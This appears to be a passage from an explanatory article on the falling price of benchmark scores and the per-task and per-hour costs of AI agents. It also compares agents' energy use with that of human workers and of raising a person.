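| A fixed benchmark score | April 2024 to November 2025 | Down 5- to 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
| A fixed benchmark score | Since 2023 | Down 13-fold | Roodman and Bye |
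| The best score any model can reach | April 2024 to November 2025 | Up 3- to 18-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
| A completed task at fixed capability | April 2025 to July 2026 | Unclear | Zhu |

The studies disagree partly because Zhu averages over the whole market, while the other two follow the cheapest models at each level. Zhu's 40% estimate ranges from 29% to 59% depending on the statistical method and benchmarks used, and almost all the decline came in 2025.

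The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen sharply. According to Roodman and Bye, answering science questions at 75% accuracy cost 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model from January 2025, and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. But answering a multiple-choice question is very different from finishing a job. The benchmark closest to paid work in Gundlach's study is SWE-bench Verified, which consists of faults in real software. The best estimate is that the price of a given score on it fell 4.7-fold each year, but the data are too sparse to rule out a rise of almost half.

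Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task directly but couldn't. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. One version of the calculation allows any change in price from a fall of almost half each year to a fourfold rise. The first version of the paper reported a result per task, and Zhu withdrew it in November.

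Prices may also differ from costs, but investor subsidies are probably not the main reason prices have fallen. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies run at a loss, so investors are paying for part of the decline. However, any provider can run an open model, which leaves little room for one company to set an artificial price, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed score with open models fell by a factor of about 4.6 each year.

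### Cheaper tokens, dearer tasks

The cost of running a model on a task is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much computation, so it costs ten times as much as the old one did. The price of a fixed score can therefore fall while the price of the best score rises.

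Agents use many tokens because they reread their work at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the context. After 50 steps the context holds 100,000 tokens, but the model has read about 2.6 million in total. After 100 steps it has read about 10 million, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the reading. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the median request from GitHub Copilot's coding agent has 68,000 tokens of context, compared with about 1,000 for a question to a chatbot.

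Caching, which saves the results of earlier reading, makes most of this cheap. About 93% of the context in the median Copilot request was already cached. In the coding runs that *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) analyses, cached text made up 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the spending when the model reasoned briefly. The model's output accounted for more than half the spending, though it was under 4% of the tokens.

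The cost of a task can also fall when the price per token rises. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that both solved about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to do this. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million, and the total cost was about a third as much even though each token cost more.

### What an agent costs per hour

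In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* what agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. He used a METR chart that shows how a model's time horizon grows as the spending allowed on each task increases. He divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly rate, which he compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

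At the task lengths where each was cheapest, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3). Hourly costs rose steeply as tasks approached the longest a model could do, reaching $13 for Grok 4 and $350 for o3. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

These rates are for attempts, half of which fail. A 45-minute task costs $90 at the engineer's rate and about $10 at GPT-5's, so GPT-5 saves money if checking each attempt costs less than $35, or about 18 minutes of the engineer's time. On a two-hour task, the attempt alone costs as much as the engineer, so GPT-5 wouldn't save money even if checking were free.

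Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising as horizons grew, so the longest tasks a model can do may be uneconomical when it comes out. He warned that METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were only estimates, and that the true costs could be several times lower. The models are also from 2025, and if prices have kept falling as Gundlach and colleagues found, the same tasks would cost a fifth as much or less a year later. An employer who waits a year may therefore get a new model's longest tasks at a reasonable price.

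### Energy per task

A brain runs on 20 watts and a whole body on roughly 100. The brain corresponds more closely to a computer's processors and the body to the complete machine, so an entire computer's power is better compared with the body's 100 watts, though people often compare it with the brain's 20.

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured a coding agent at work on a computer with two Nvidia graphics processors. One SWE-bench task took 2,989 kilojoules, or 0.83 kilowatt-hours (kWh), for the whole machine. The graphics processors used a little over half of that. If a person would need an hour for the same task, the comparison looks like this:

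| What is counted | Person | Machine | Machine's use compared with the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, or graphics processors | 0.02 kWh | 0.47 kWh | 24 times |
| Body, or whole computer | 0.1 kWh | 0.83 kWh | 8 times |

Neither row includes the person's own computer or the cooling in a data centre, and failed runs would add to the machine's total. But this machine served only one agent, and it used 63 times as much energy per token as it did when answering many requests at once. Sharing the machine among agents would close only part of that gap, since an agent also spends time running tools and rereading a growing context.

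Energy figures for chatbots are a poor guide to how much energy an agent uses to finish a task. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) points out that an agent can turn one request into several calls to a model. Its estimates leave out the electricity that search engines and other outside tools use, so they aren't directly comparable with the measured run.

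The brain is far more energy-efficient than digital hardware, but this has little effect on what a task costs. The measured run used about 12 cents' worth of electricity at 15 cents per kWh. At that price, even a computer that drew 10,000 times as much power as a brain would use only $30 of electricity an hour.

### Raising a person and training a model

*Quote of the day by Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defending AI's energy use: "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." He is right that it's unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. At 100 watts, a human body uses about 17.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) in 20 years, including about 3.5 MWh used by the brain.

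Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the 10¹² FLOP per joule that Sharma assumes for newer chips, this would take about 140,000 MWh, as much energy as 8,000 people's bodies use in their first 20 years. The older chips xAI had would have used more. These totals exclude the energy used to grow and transport food and to run a company's failed experiments.

The remark is weaker as a defence of building more data centres. Parents don't raise children to supply firms with accounts clerks, and replacing a clerk with a model doesn't recover the energy used to raise her. Training the model therefore adds to the world's energy use.

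Copying helps the model much more. If people use a model for a billion tasks, the 140,000 MWh used to train it comes to 0.14 kWh per task, much less than the 0.83 kWh the agent's run used. A person can spread the energy of her upbringing only over her own career, and 17.5 MWh over 80,000 working hours comes to 0.22 kWh an hour.

The cost of training can be divided among tasks in the same way. A model that costs $1 billion to train adds $1 to the cost of each task if it does a billion of them. But companies replace their models quickly, and one that lasts six months would have to do about 5.5 million tasks a day to reach that number. Training adds more to the cost of each task when the skill is rarely needed. If a company spends $1 million on expert examples for a task that comes up 1,000 times, the examples add $1,000 to the cost of each one.

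### When the dearer machine is worth it

The break-even formula leaves out time, and sometimes customers are paying for speed. Suppose a fault in an online shop loses $500 an hour at night, and an engineer charges $100 but takes three hours to arrive and fix it. The fault costs the shop $1,600. Now suppose an agent charges $150 per attempt, takes ten minutes and fixes half of such faults, and the shop calls the engineer when it fails. Trying the agent first lowers the average cost to about $1,030, even though the agent charges more than the engineer.

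Copies of a model can also work in parallel. One lawyer who spends an hour on each of 10,000 contracts would need five years, while 1,000 copies that take six minutes per contract would finish in an hour. If a person then spends five minutes checking each contract, the checking takes over 800 hours, so a firm with a deadline needs either many checkers or work it can verify by checking a sample.

In other cases, nobody would do the work without the machine. A small firm might never pay $100 to translate a manual if the translation is worth only $30 to it. The machine is then worth using if its success rate multiplied by the value of the result exceeds the cost of trying and checking. At a 50% success rate, the expected value is $15, which exceeds the $6 cost of a $1 attempt and a $5 check. The same machine might still be too unreliable for a firm that already employs a translator.
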